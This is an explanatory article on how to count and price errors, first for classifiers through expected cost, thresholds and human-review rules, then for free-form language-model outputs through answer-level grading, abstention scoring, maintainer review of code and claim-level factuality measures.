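# Defining error and verification costs for free-form generative model outputs

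## How classifier errors are priced, and why free text is harder

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category from a fixed list. It might sort email into spam and ordinary mail, or brain scans into those with and without tumours. A generative model produces free-form output, meaning text or other work that it composes itself instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. The best-known kind, the large language model, writes text such as summaries, contract clauses and computer programs. Free-form output can be wrong, just as a label can, so anyone who relies on it needs to know how often it is wrong, what the errors cost, and whether checking is worth the money.

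Engineers have had a workable method for classifiers since the 1950s. They count the errors of each kind, assign each kind a cost, and use the costs to decide when the program should act alone and when a person should review the case. With free-form output, problems arise early in this process.

### What the two kinds of model return

In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) define classification as taking one input and returning one member of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers also return a probability for every class. In the textbook's worked example, a program counts features of a film review, such as its positive and negative words, then weights and adds the counts and converts the total into a probability of 0.70 that the review is favourable. A separate step turns the probability into a label, by default "favourable" if it is above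 0.5. Because this step is separate, the classifier's owner can change the cutoff without retraining the classifier.

A language model also returns probabilities, but for the next token, which is a word or part of one. A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. Each draw is formally a classification, with the vocabulary as the list of classes, but the finished answer doesn't come from a list made beforehand, and a second run may produce a different one. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that the token probabilities measure how well a model predicts text, not whether an answer is factual or solves the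 user's task.

### Counting a classifier's errors

Take a company whose support inbox receives 1,000 messages, of which 100 are urgent. A classifier flags the ones that look urgent. It finds 80 of the 100, misses 20, and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 ordinary messages. A confusion matrix is a table that crosses the true class of each item with the program's decision:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
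|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Not urgent | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means only that an item belongs to the class the program is meant to detect. The base rate is the share of items in that class, here 10%. For a checker that detects wrong answers, the base rate is the share of answers that are wrong. Recall is the share of urgent messages that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.71, and is low if either of them is low.

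Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 93.5%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 90%. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which 95% of items belong to one class and a classifier with 90% accuracy does worse than always naming that class. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning*, a survey by Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues (2025), therefore advises using accuracy mainly for data in which the classes are about equally common.

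Precision also has a weakness, because it falls when urgent messages become rarer, even if the classifier is just as good. Suppose that next month only 20 messages in 1,000 are urgent, while the classifier still finds 80% of the urgent ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It now raises 16 correct flags and 49 wrong ones, so precision drops from 64% to 25%.

### Putting prices in the cells

If a missed urgent message costs the company $50 and a false flag costs $5, the 20 misses cost $1,000 and the 45 false flags cost $225. The total is $1,225, or about $1.23 per message. The cost matrix gives the cost of each cell in the confusion matrix, and the expected cost is the average cost per item.

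Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, writes the expected cost as a sum over the cells. Each cell contributes its price, times the base rate of the true class, times the share of that class that receives the decision. For the inbox, where correct decisions cost nothing extra:

0.10 × 0.20 × $50 + 0.90 × 0.05 × $5 = $1.00 + $0.225 = $1.225

This formula treats the base rate as a separate factor, so an evaluator can test a classifier on one mix of messages and calculate the cost of its errors on another. If 2% of messages are urgent, the same classifier's errors cost about $0.45 per message.

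Using the classifier costs an expected $1.23 a message, compared with $4.50 for flagging every message and $5 for flagging none. Ferrer divides the classifier's expected cost by the cheaper of those two alternatives, which gives 0.27 here. A result above 1 would mean that the company should ignore the classifier and make the same decision every time.

Several familiar measures are expected costs with the individual error costs left unstated. The plain error rate assigns the same cost to every mistake. The balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the classes, weights each mistake in inverse proportion to how common the true class is. In this inbox, that makes a miss nine times as costly as a false flag, which is close to the real ratio of ten only by coincidence. At a base rate of 2%, the implied ratio would be 49, even if the dollar costs had not changed. Ferrer and colleagues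 recommend expected cost for every classification task, with error costs chosen to suit the task.

All the costs in a matrix should be measured from the same baseline. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, criticises the matrix published with a well-known set of German loan applications. It charges 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and nothing for a correct decision. Suppose one bank makes one good loan and one bad loan, and refuses one good applicant and one bad one. It ends up 4 units poorer, while a bank that makes four good loans ends up 4 units richer. The difference is 8, but the matrix puts it at 6 because it mixes money lost with profit forgone. In this case the matrix still leads to the right loan decisions, since each entry correctly measures how much worse an error is than the right decision for the same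 applicant, but it doesn't show how much money the bank gains or loses overall. The inbox figures also measure errors relative to correct decisions, so the $1,225 is the cost the errors add, not the total cost of running the inbox.

### The threshold rule

The same prices fix the point at which the program should flag a message. Let q be the probability that the message is urgent. Leaving it unflagged costs 50q dollars on average, and flagging it costs 5(1 − q). Flagging is cheaper when

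5(1 − q) < 50q, that is, when q > 5/55, or about 9%.

Because a miss costs ten times as much as a false positive, the company should flag even some messages that are very probably not urgent. Elkan makes the same point about a bank that refuses a large card payment although the payment is most likely legitimate. In general, if correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two error costs. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so $500 for a miss and $50 for a false positive would give the same 9%.

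All this assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 40% of the messages scored at 0.40 are urgent. Suppose instead that 12% of the messages scored at 0.05 are urgent. The rule leaves them unflagged, at an expected cost of $6.00 each, when flagging them would cost $4.40 each. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and popular family, tend to give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank items in roughly the right order. For these classifiers, the practical remedy is to test different cutoffs on labelled data and choose the best one.

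A change in the base rate also makes the scores miscalibrated, and Elkan proves an exact correction for this. It assumes that the mix of urgent and ordinary messages has changed but that the messages within each class look the same as before. The correction multiplies the odds of urgency by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. A message that scored 0.40 when 10% of messages were urgent should score about 0.11 when 2% are, which is still slightly above the 9% threshold.

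Prices can also differ from item to item within one cell. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, and refusing a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was not. These figures imply that the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, but a $100 payment only above about 15%. This variation causes no difficulty because the bank knows the amount before it decides.

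### Chow's rule: when to ask a person

The program may have a third option, called rejection, of making no decision and passing the item on. The theory of this option grew out of machines that read printed characters. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), Chow designed such a machine to minimise expected risk, given costs assigned in advance to its decisions. Chow later worked out the best rejection rule and the trade-off between errors and rejections in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

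Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state that a classifier should reject an item when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold set by the relative costs of an error and a rejection. With two classes, an error cost of 1 and a rejection cost of c, the classifier should reject items whose probability of belonging to a given class lies between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2, so the classifier decides by itself only when that probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8.

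When errors have unequal costs, the general version of the rule applies, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) set out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. An item goes to a person if review costs less than the automatic decision with the lowest expected cost. In the inbox example, leaving a message unflagged has an expected cost of 50q, and flagging it has an expected cost of 5(1 − q). If a review costs $2, the company should review messages with scores between 4% and 60%, leave those with lower scores unflagged and flag those with higher scores. The expected cost of the better automatic decision peaks at $4.55, at the 9% threshold, so if a review costs more than that, the company should decide every message automatically.

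Hellman and Raviv's analysis puts an upper limit on how much work this might make. Suppose a classifier that always picks the likelier class errs on 5% of items when it has to decide them all, and a person takes every item with more than a 20% chance of error. The person then reviews at most a quarter of the items, because if more items were that risky, the classifier's errors on them alone would exceed 5% of all items.

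Chow's rule rejects ambiguous items, those whose scores fall in the middle. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a second reason to reject, novelty, which means that an input is unlike anything in the training data. A classifier can give a wrong label a high score on such an input, and a cutoff on the score will then miss the error. Catching these errors requires a separate test of how similar the input is to the training data.

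### Review on a fixed budget

Managers often know how many items their staff can review but not how the cost of a review compares with the cost of an error. Franc and colleagues show that the best policy has the same form whether the manager sets a cost for each review, a ceiling on the error cost of the items decided automatically, or a minimum share of items to decide automatically. The policy ranks items by the expected cost of deciding them automatically and sends those above a cutoff to reviewers.

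Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, turn this into a planning tool. The program rejects items that score below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a person, with each review costing one unit. The user sets a review budget and looks for the best pair of thresholds within it. In simulations of 10,000 items, with scores clustered near 0 and near 1, the best F1 score with a budget of 20% of decisions was about 0.93, and each further increase in review improved F1 by less. On their own record-matching system, which decides whether two database records match, F1 passed 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs under review. This second figure deserves some caution because Muric and Minton had no true labels for those pairs and computed F1 by assuming that the scores were calibrated.

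The choice of goal matters as much as the budget. The framework's main formula counts only true positives, and taken literally a program could maximise that by accepting everything and reviewing almost nothing. A footnote offers the total of correct decisions as an alternative, and under that goal the reviewer should take the items nearest 0.5. Under F1 the most useful region for review generally sits lower. Muric and Minton mention error prices as a possible extension but leave them aside. The inbox shows what they would do. Suppose its scores fall into four calibrated bands:

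| Score | Messages | Urgent | Automatic decision | Cost of errors | Per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 54 | Flag | $30 | $0.50 |
| 0.40 | 65 | 26 | Flag | $195 | $3.00 |
| 0.08 | 150 | 12 | Leave | $600 | $4.00 |
| About 0.01 | 725 | 8 | Leave | $400 | $0.55 |

If the company can afford 150 reviews at $2 each, it should spend all of them on the 0.08 band, where $300 of review prevents $600 of errors. If its goal were accuracy, it would start with the 0.40 band instead. With 215 reviews, the company can cover both bands, which lowers its total cost from $1,225 to $860. Half of the $860 is for review and half is for the remaining errors. It should stop there, because the 216th review would cost $2 and save only about 55 cents.

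These sums assume that the reviewer is never wrong, a simplification Muric and Minton make deliberately to keep the effect of the thresholds clear. If the reviewer instead overlooks one urgent message in ten, reviewing the 0.08 band still saves money, at $360 against $600. But reviewing the 0.40 band now costs $260 ($130 for review and $130 in expected misses), which is more than the $195 it would cost to flag the whole band.

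### Where free text departs from this

The method can still work when the output is long. To score speech recognition, Ferrer and colleagues explain, engineers align the program's transcript with a reference, count the inserted, missing and substituted words, and divide the total by the number of words in the reference. This works because the speaker said one particular thing. A request for an explanation, however, has many good answers that differ in wording, order and detail. Raschka adds that a summary can get every fact right and still leave out the main limitation of the report it summarises.

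The inbox arithmetic depends on five assumptions that are harder to satisfy with free-form output: the possible answers form a closed list, each item has one right answer, someone can count the negatives, all errors in a cell cost the same, and all reviews cost roughly the same.

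## Deciding when a whole answer counts as wrong

The first two of these assumptions, a closed list of answers and one right answer per item, fail when a model writes in sentences. An evaluator can still count errors by judging each whole answer as either wrong or satisfactory. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) does this with a function s that returns 1 if a text y is an error and 0 if it is satisfactory. The answer-level error rate, p, is the average of s over a set of outputs. If a model answers 200 customer questions and s returns 1 for 30 of them, p is 15%.

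Zellinger and Thomson assume that such a function exists and go on to price the errors, but building the function is the hard part. The function, written s(y), doesn't take the question as an input, although "30 days" may be right for one customer and wrong for another. It can also take a reference answer, a correct answer that someone prepared in advance. Whoever builds s still has to decide how far an output may differ from the reference, whether one false remark makes an otherwise correct reply wrong, who judges the replies, and what happens when the model declines to answer. A support team might call a reply wrong only if it would mislead the customer, while the company's lawyers might reject any reply containing a sentence the company can't defend. The two groups would report different error rates for the same replies.

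### Same words or same meaning

Exact match is the strictest choice: s returns 0 only if the output is identical to the reference. It takes almost no resources to run, gives the same result every time and leaves no room for dispute. It suits part numbers, dates in a fixed format and the final figure of a calculation, but it is far too strict for sentences. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Kamalloo and colleagues that exact match and similar word-overlap measures understated the accuracy of language models by more than 50%.

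Accepting any output that means the same as the reference fixes the problem of paraphrase, but it doesn't settle how to grade an answer that contains less than the reference, or more, or something different and equally right. Yotkova and colleagues therefore sort answers into eight classes. Five of the classes contain no false information, and the table gives an example of each for the request "Name three cities in Europe", with "Paris, Rome, Madrid" as the reference. The other three are contaminated answers, which add something false to a correct answer ("Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo"), answers that contradict the reference or the question, and all remaining mistakes.

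To see how real models behave, the researchers put about 1,000 questions to three models, all of them old by now, and had a person assign each answer to a class. Their counts make it possible to work out the error rate under progressively looser standards:

| Loosest answer that passes | Example | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome, Madrid | 89% | 92% | 95% |
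| Equivalent | The capitals of France, Italy and Spain | 62% | 68% | 66% |
| Correct alternative | Oslo, Vienna, Prague | 39% | 58% | 41% |
| Correct but wordy | Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals | 17% | 47% | 19% |
| Incomplete | Paris and Rome | 14% | 22% | 12% |

GPT-4o's error rate on the same answers falls from 89% under exact match to 14% when every correct alternative counts as right. The ranking also changes, because Gemini does slightly better than Qwen under exact match but 17 points worse under the looser rule.

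The distinction between wordy and contaminated answers also affects the error count. A rule against all additions would have rejected 213 correct but wordy answers from GPT-4o to catch only six contaminated ones. However, these were short answers to school and university questions, and longer texts give a model more room to add something false.

A person can apply these distinctions, but a program has trouble with them. CAP, a scoring program that Yotkova and colleagues built, turns the question and each answer into a statement. A second model then estimates, in both directions, whether one statement implies the other, contradicts it or leaves it open. The score for each direction is the probability of "implies" plus 0.3 times the probability of "leaves open", and the direction from reference to output carries 85% of the weight. Given two answers of different quality, CAP scored the better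 one higher in 78% of cases, compared with 61% for the best older measure and an expected 50% for guessing.

The weights also explain where CAP fails. An incomplete answer follows from the reference but doesn't imply it, so in the ideal case it scores 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.3, or about 0.90. A correct but wordy answer implies the reference but doesn't follow from it, so it scores 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15, or about 0.41. As a result, CAP scored the wordy answer above the incomplete one only 16% of the time, although the researchers rank the wordy answer higher. A correct alternative, where neither statement implies the other, scores 0.30 by the same calculation. The three models' correct alternatives averaged between 0.27 and 0.32, while Gemini's plainly wrong answers averaged 0.39. A cutoff low enough to pass Gemini's typical correct alternative would therefore also pass its typical wrong answer. This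 happens because CAP relies on a single reference, and any similar measure will have the same problem when a question has many right answers.

### When the model declines to answer

A model may also reply that it doesn't know, which is called abstention. The function s has no good value for abstention. Scoring it as an error treats an honest refusal like a false statement, and scoring it as satisfactory would give a perfect score to a model that never answers anything. Zellinger and Thomson record abstention as a separate outcome.

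A model that can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline has more than one error rate. Suppose it gets 60 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines 15. Its error rate is 25% over all questions, which is the chance that someone who asks a question gets a wrong answer. Over the 85 questions it attempted, the rate is 29%, which is the chance that an answer it gives is wrong. If the model declined more questions at random, the first rate would fall and the second would stay the same. To lower the second, it has to decline questions it would have got wrong.

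OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from 2024, grades replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It reports the share of correct answers among all questions (60% in the example) and among attempted ones (71%), along with their harmonic mean (65%), which combines them as F1 combines precision and recall. The SimpleQA paper also suggests a simpler score, in which a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses a chosen amount.

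Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, adopted that suggestion and deducted one point for each wrong answer. Their benchmark has 6,000 expert-level questions, with instructions to answer only if confident. A grading model sorts the replies into four groups, one of which is for partially correct answers, such as "25" when the reference for the heat content of a fuel is 24.8. The main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions, so the model in the earlier example would score 35.

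They also report a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not fully correct. In the example, this is 25 out of 40, or 63%. The same 100 replies therefore give rates of 25%, 29% or 63% depending on the denominator, so a rate is hard to interpret unless its denominator is reported too.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, scoring zero, would have come fourth. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 4.8, even though GPT-5 gave more correct answers (39% against 36%). GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81% implies that it got about 49% of the questions wrong.

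Scores have risen a lot since, even though a revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its score implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. A user who can easily spot a wrong answer might still prefer Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it isn't in the top three, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly.

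### Passing tests and satisfying an expert

An evaluator can check some outputs, mainly computer programs, by what they do instead of how they read. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, with automatic tests that a proposed fix has to pass. Tests are fast and repeatable, and in principle they accept any solution that works, however it is written.

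In practice, tests sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Many of the tests come from the change that originally fixed the problem, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that they can be too strict because they were written to check that one change. A test may require a particular function name or error message that isn't in the task description. Tests can also be too lax, since they miss any fault they don't trigger.

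The alternative is to ask the person who would have to use or maintain the result. In open-source software, this is the maintainer, who decides whether to merge a proposed change (a pull request) into the project. The research organisation METR has compared the two standards twice.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, looking for faults in function, test coverage, documentation, formatting and general quality. None was fit to merge as it stood, including four that had passed the tests, and one of those four had a fault in its core function. The agent's success rate therefore depended heavily on the standard used, though the sample was small and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers.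 The reviewers also estimated that the four passing submissions needed only 26 minutes of repair on average, compared with the 1.3 hours per task that the original developers had taken. Marking answers only as right or wrong would not distinguish such nearly finished work from useless work.

In the follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four actual maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of those. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model whose changes are accepted on 34% of problems scores 50%. Scores based on maintainers' decisions were 35 percentage points below scores based on the tests before this adjustment,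 and about 24 points below after it. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

Some of the rejections were for style, but others were for code that didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Changes that failed the tests were rarely valid. In a small sample of them, maintainers found a valid solution to only one of 27 problems. The models had a single attempt and none of the feedback a human contributor would normally get, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may well have changed.

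Expert acceptance comes closest to what the user needs, but it is still an imperfect test, because the experts accepted only 68% of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted. Most of the disagreement seems to be over finishing touches, since the experts rated about 85% of those changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

Writing down expert judgement beforehand can make it more repeatable. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, had maintainers of 36 projects draw up criteria for each task and mark some as blockers, meaning that failing them would stop a merge. A solution that fails any blocker counts as an error. In one task, the model had to route all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. A test of the output would pass this solution,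 because users would see the same text either way. The solution failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Artificial Analysis now runs a second version of the FrontierCode benchmark, with 132 tasks.

### Losing to a human

A slide deck or a business plan may have no tests, and an expert may find it easier to say which of two versions is better than whether one is good enough. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked professionals to rank unlabelled work by models and by experienced people. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. Ranking lets experts consider qualities, such as layout and judgement, that are hard to write down as criteria.

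A loss shows only that the human's version was better, so the other 52.4% is not an error rate. Suppose two equally skilled accountants each write 100 reports, all fit to send to the client. If an expert has to pick a winner from each pair, each accountant will lose about 50 comparisons, even though both have an error rate of zero. An unusable version can also win if the other is unusable too. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, some of which a user could presumably fix in minutes. Experts also agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons, so some of the losses would have been wins with a different judge.

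A win rate alone is a reasonable guide to which model to choose, but a poor estimate of p. It is more informative about errors if the expert also judges whether the work is usable as it is.

### From one prompt to a probability

Since a language model draws its words at random, s may return 0 for one answer to a prompt and 1 for the next. Each prompt x therefore has an error probability, p(x), which is the share of answers that would be wrong if the model answered that prompt a very large number of times. An evaluator can estimate p(x) by generating several answers, judging each one and taking the average. Two errors in five answers give an estimate of 40%. Lu and colleagues run each model five times on every task and average the results.

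Five runs give only a rough estimate of a model's error rate on a single prompt. A model that fails 45% of the time will get all five answers right in about one set of five in 20. To estimate the average error rate over many prompts, adding new prompts is usually better than repeating old ones. Jackson and colleagues ask each of their 6,000 questions once, because ten repetitions with a sample of models barely changed the overall score.

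The repetitions show how errors are distributed across prompts. Suppose two models both have an error rate of 20%. One always fails on the same 20 prompts out of 100, and the other fails on every prompt one time in five. Running each prompt once would not distinguish them. Retrying a failed prompt never helps with the first model, but with the second it has an 80% chance of producing a correct answer, provided someone notices that the first answer was wrong.

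Grades can vary with the judge as well as with the model's output. Patwardhan and colleagues drew three outputs per prompt and had three people grade each one, which lets an analyst separate the two kinds of variation. If each output gets only one grade, each from a different person, an estimate of p(x) mixes them.

An estimate of p(x) describes the prompt, not the particular answer, although it looks much like the score q that a classifier attaches to a message. If a model answers "30 days" three times and "60 days" twice, and 30 is correct, then p(x) is about 40%, but a customer who is told "60 days" has certainly received a wrong answer.

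## Counting errors inside an answer

An answer-level error rate counts a biography with one wrong date and a biography that is mostly invented as one error each. An evaluator who wants to tell them apart needs a smaller error unit. The unit can be a claim (a single statement that is either true or false), a passage that a reader marks as faulty, or a point that the answer should have made. Changing the unit can change the error rate of the same text from 10% to 100%.

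### Splitting an answer into claims

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed a method for counting claims that later work followed. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Other annotators marked facts that had nothing to do with the person as irrelevant and labelled the rest as supported or not supported by the English Wikipedia. A biography's FActScore is the share of its facts that are supported, which is its precision. The remaining share is its claim-level error rate, except that it also includes the irrelevant facts.

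The systems are long out of date, but the results show why a smaller unit was useful. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them, or about 65% of the relevant ones. If one unsupported fact were enough to fail a biography, nearly all of them would probably have failed. Even sentences were too large, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

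Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether Wikipedia supports a given fact, that all facts matter equally, and that Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself. Biographies come close to meeting these conditions, but medical advice doesn't, because a wrong dose matters more than a misspelt journal title and equal weighting counts them the same.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended the method to other subjects. A language model extracts the facts, resolves vague references such as "he", drops facts that aren't relevant to the question, and checks the rest with Google Search. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE kept statements nobody could check, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV", and split the text too finely. It extracted four claims from a single description of a museum: that the subject is a place, a museum, one of the best of its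 kind, and one of the best of its kind in the world. If the description is true, SAFE counts four correct claims where a reader would see one.

Song and colleagues' own method, VeriScore, is still in use in 2026. A model reads each sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after, and writes out the claims so that each makes sense on its own. It skips opinions, advice and fiction. The program then enters each claim into a search engine, and a model labels the claim as supported only if the results back every part of it. Here is how an invented reply about a museum might pass through these steps:

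| Text of the reply | Claim | Search results | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1994 | The Harbour Museum opened in 1994 | Two news reports give 1994 | Supported |
| and looks like a ship under sail. | None, since nobody can check a comparison | | |
| Its architect also built the town library. | The Harbour Museum's architect built the town library | Nothing relevant | Unsupported |
| Entry is free. | Entry to the Harbour Museum is free | The museum's site lists a $12 ticket | Unsupported |

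One of the three claims has support, so precision is 33% and the claim-level error rate is 67%. Neither figure includes the comparison with a ship. How much of a text these figures leave out depends on the kind of writing. Song and colleagues found 2.3 checkable claims per sentence when a model continued a non-fiction book but only 0.03 when it wrote a story, so a claim-level error rate for a story covers almost none of the text.

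"Unsupported" also covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it neither supports nor contradicts. The reply is wrong about the ticket price, but it may be right about the library. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. The researchers then merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single category, as most later work does.

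A claim-level error rate depends heavily on which source the evaluator uses to check the claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same model-written biographies against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. Precision was about 20 points lower with Wikipedia, and the ranking of the models changed. Anyone reporting such a rate should therefore name the source.

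### How splitting changes the count and the meaning

Language models now do most of the splitting of answers into claims, and on factual text they rarely distort what the answer says. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) manually audited 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Of these, 409 were faithful to the answer, though 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text. The model missed only three claims. The sample is small and the encyclopaedic answers are fairly easy to split, but the result suggests that outright copying errors are not the main problem.

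A larger problem is that many different lists of claims can be faithful to the same text. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, compared several splitters on six test sets. One produced 1.7 claims per text on average and another produced 22.9. Their own produced about eight and led to more accurate verdicts than either. If one splitter finds eight claims in a paragraph, another finds 23, and each list contains two false claims, the error rate is 25% on the first list and 9% on the second. Amatya and colleagues ran a single splitter, VeriScore, twice on the same responses and got identical lists for fewer than half of them.

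Splitting can also remove the conditions that make a statement true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a text that says France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. The claim "France has a population of 64.5 million" omits both conditions, and a checker may reject it because a source that includes the overseas departments gives a higher number. If the claim keeps its conditions, as in VeriScore, one wrong year makes the whole claim false.

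Liu and colleagues address this by storing the core statement and attaching each condition to it as a separate unit. The checker sees everything together but can mark the year alone as wrong. Their example text also says that France is in Europe. If the year were wrong, precision would be 50% with VeriScore's two claims and 75% with TriQua's four units. On ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from those of human annotators by 8.2 points on average and VeriScore's by 9.0, so TriQua's gain is modest.

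Judging the pieces separately can do worse damage. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small open models judge whether evidence supported a claim, either directly or after dividing the claim into who, what, when, where, why and how. On FEVER, a benchmark of short claims, Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1% when it divided the claims. Documents may support each piece separately even though none supports the combination. A final check against the complete claim raised accuracy to 78.7%. Across the ten tests where splitting lowered accuracy, this check recovered about half of the loss. Dey and Collomosse blame the rigid set of six questions rather than splitting itself, and larger models might lose less.

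Splitting still has a clear advantage because graders find small units easier to judge. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, two grading models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences, which often mix true and false statements. The evidence favours keeping dates and conditions in each claim and letting the checker see the original text.

### What the answer leaves out

Precision depends only on what the answer contains. Suppose a customer asks how to return a faulty laptop. Every sentence in the reply may be true, but the reply may still not mention that the customer should erase the disk first. Checking the reply's claims won't reveal this omission. To find it, the evaluator also needs a list of what the answer should have said. Recall is the share of that list that the answer covers.

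For the urgent messages in a support inbox, recall was easy to calculate because someone could count them. A question about a laptop comes with no such list, so somebody has to write one. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, derive it from a reference answer. A model divides the reference into scoring points and gives each a weight of 3 if it is critical, 2 if it is moderately important and 1 if it is minor. It then gives the output a credit of 1 for covering a point fully, 0.5 for covering it partly and 0 for missing it. The score is the sum of the weighted credits divided by the sum of the weights. For the laptop it might look like this:

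| Scoring point | Weight | What the reply says | Credit | Weighted credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return it within 30 days | 3 | "You have 30 days" | 1 | 3 |
| Erase your data first | 3 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Enclose the receipt | 2 | "Include any paperwork" | 0.5 | 1 |
| The refund takes ten days | 1 | "Expect your money in ten days" | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | | | 5 |

The reply's coverage is 5 out of 9, or 56%, although its precision is 100%. Yu and colleagues penalize contradictions separately, using the same weights. If the reply had said "60 days", its coverage would be 2 out of 9 and its penalty 3 out of 9.

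To test the method, they compared its scores with rankings of answers from ten models on ten tasks, such as summarising meetings and answering questions about contracts. Coverage predicted the rankings better than the contradiction penalty did on seven of the tasks. This suggests that omissions matter at least as much as contradictions in judgements of long answers. However, GPT-4o produced the rankings, so the test measures agreement with another model more than with readers.

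A weighted average can still hide a serious gap, since an answer could miss one critical point, cover a dozen minor ones, and score 80%. The FrontierCode benchmark avoids this with blockers, which are criteria that a solution must meet or fail outright. An evaluator can combine the two methods by failing any answer that misses a critical point and using the weighted score to compare the rest.

Two experts may also write different lists for the same question, which is partly why Liu and colleagues limit TriQua to precision. The objection is fair, but ignoring omissions in effect gives them a weight of zero, which is also a subjective choice and usually a worse one.

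### F1@K

SAFE came with a way to estimate recall without a list. The evaluator chooses a number K, the number of correct claims that a full answer should contain. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, give the standard definitions. If S of an answer's T claims have support, then

precision P = S / T

recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0.

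An answer with 20 claims, 18 of them supported, has a precision of 18/20 = 0.90. If K is 30, its recall is 18/30 = 0.60 and its F1@30 is 2 × 0.90 × 0.60 / 1.50 = 0.72. If the evaluator had set K at 18, recall would be 1 and the same answer would score 0.95.

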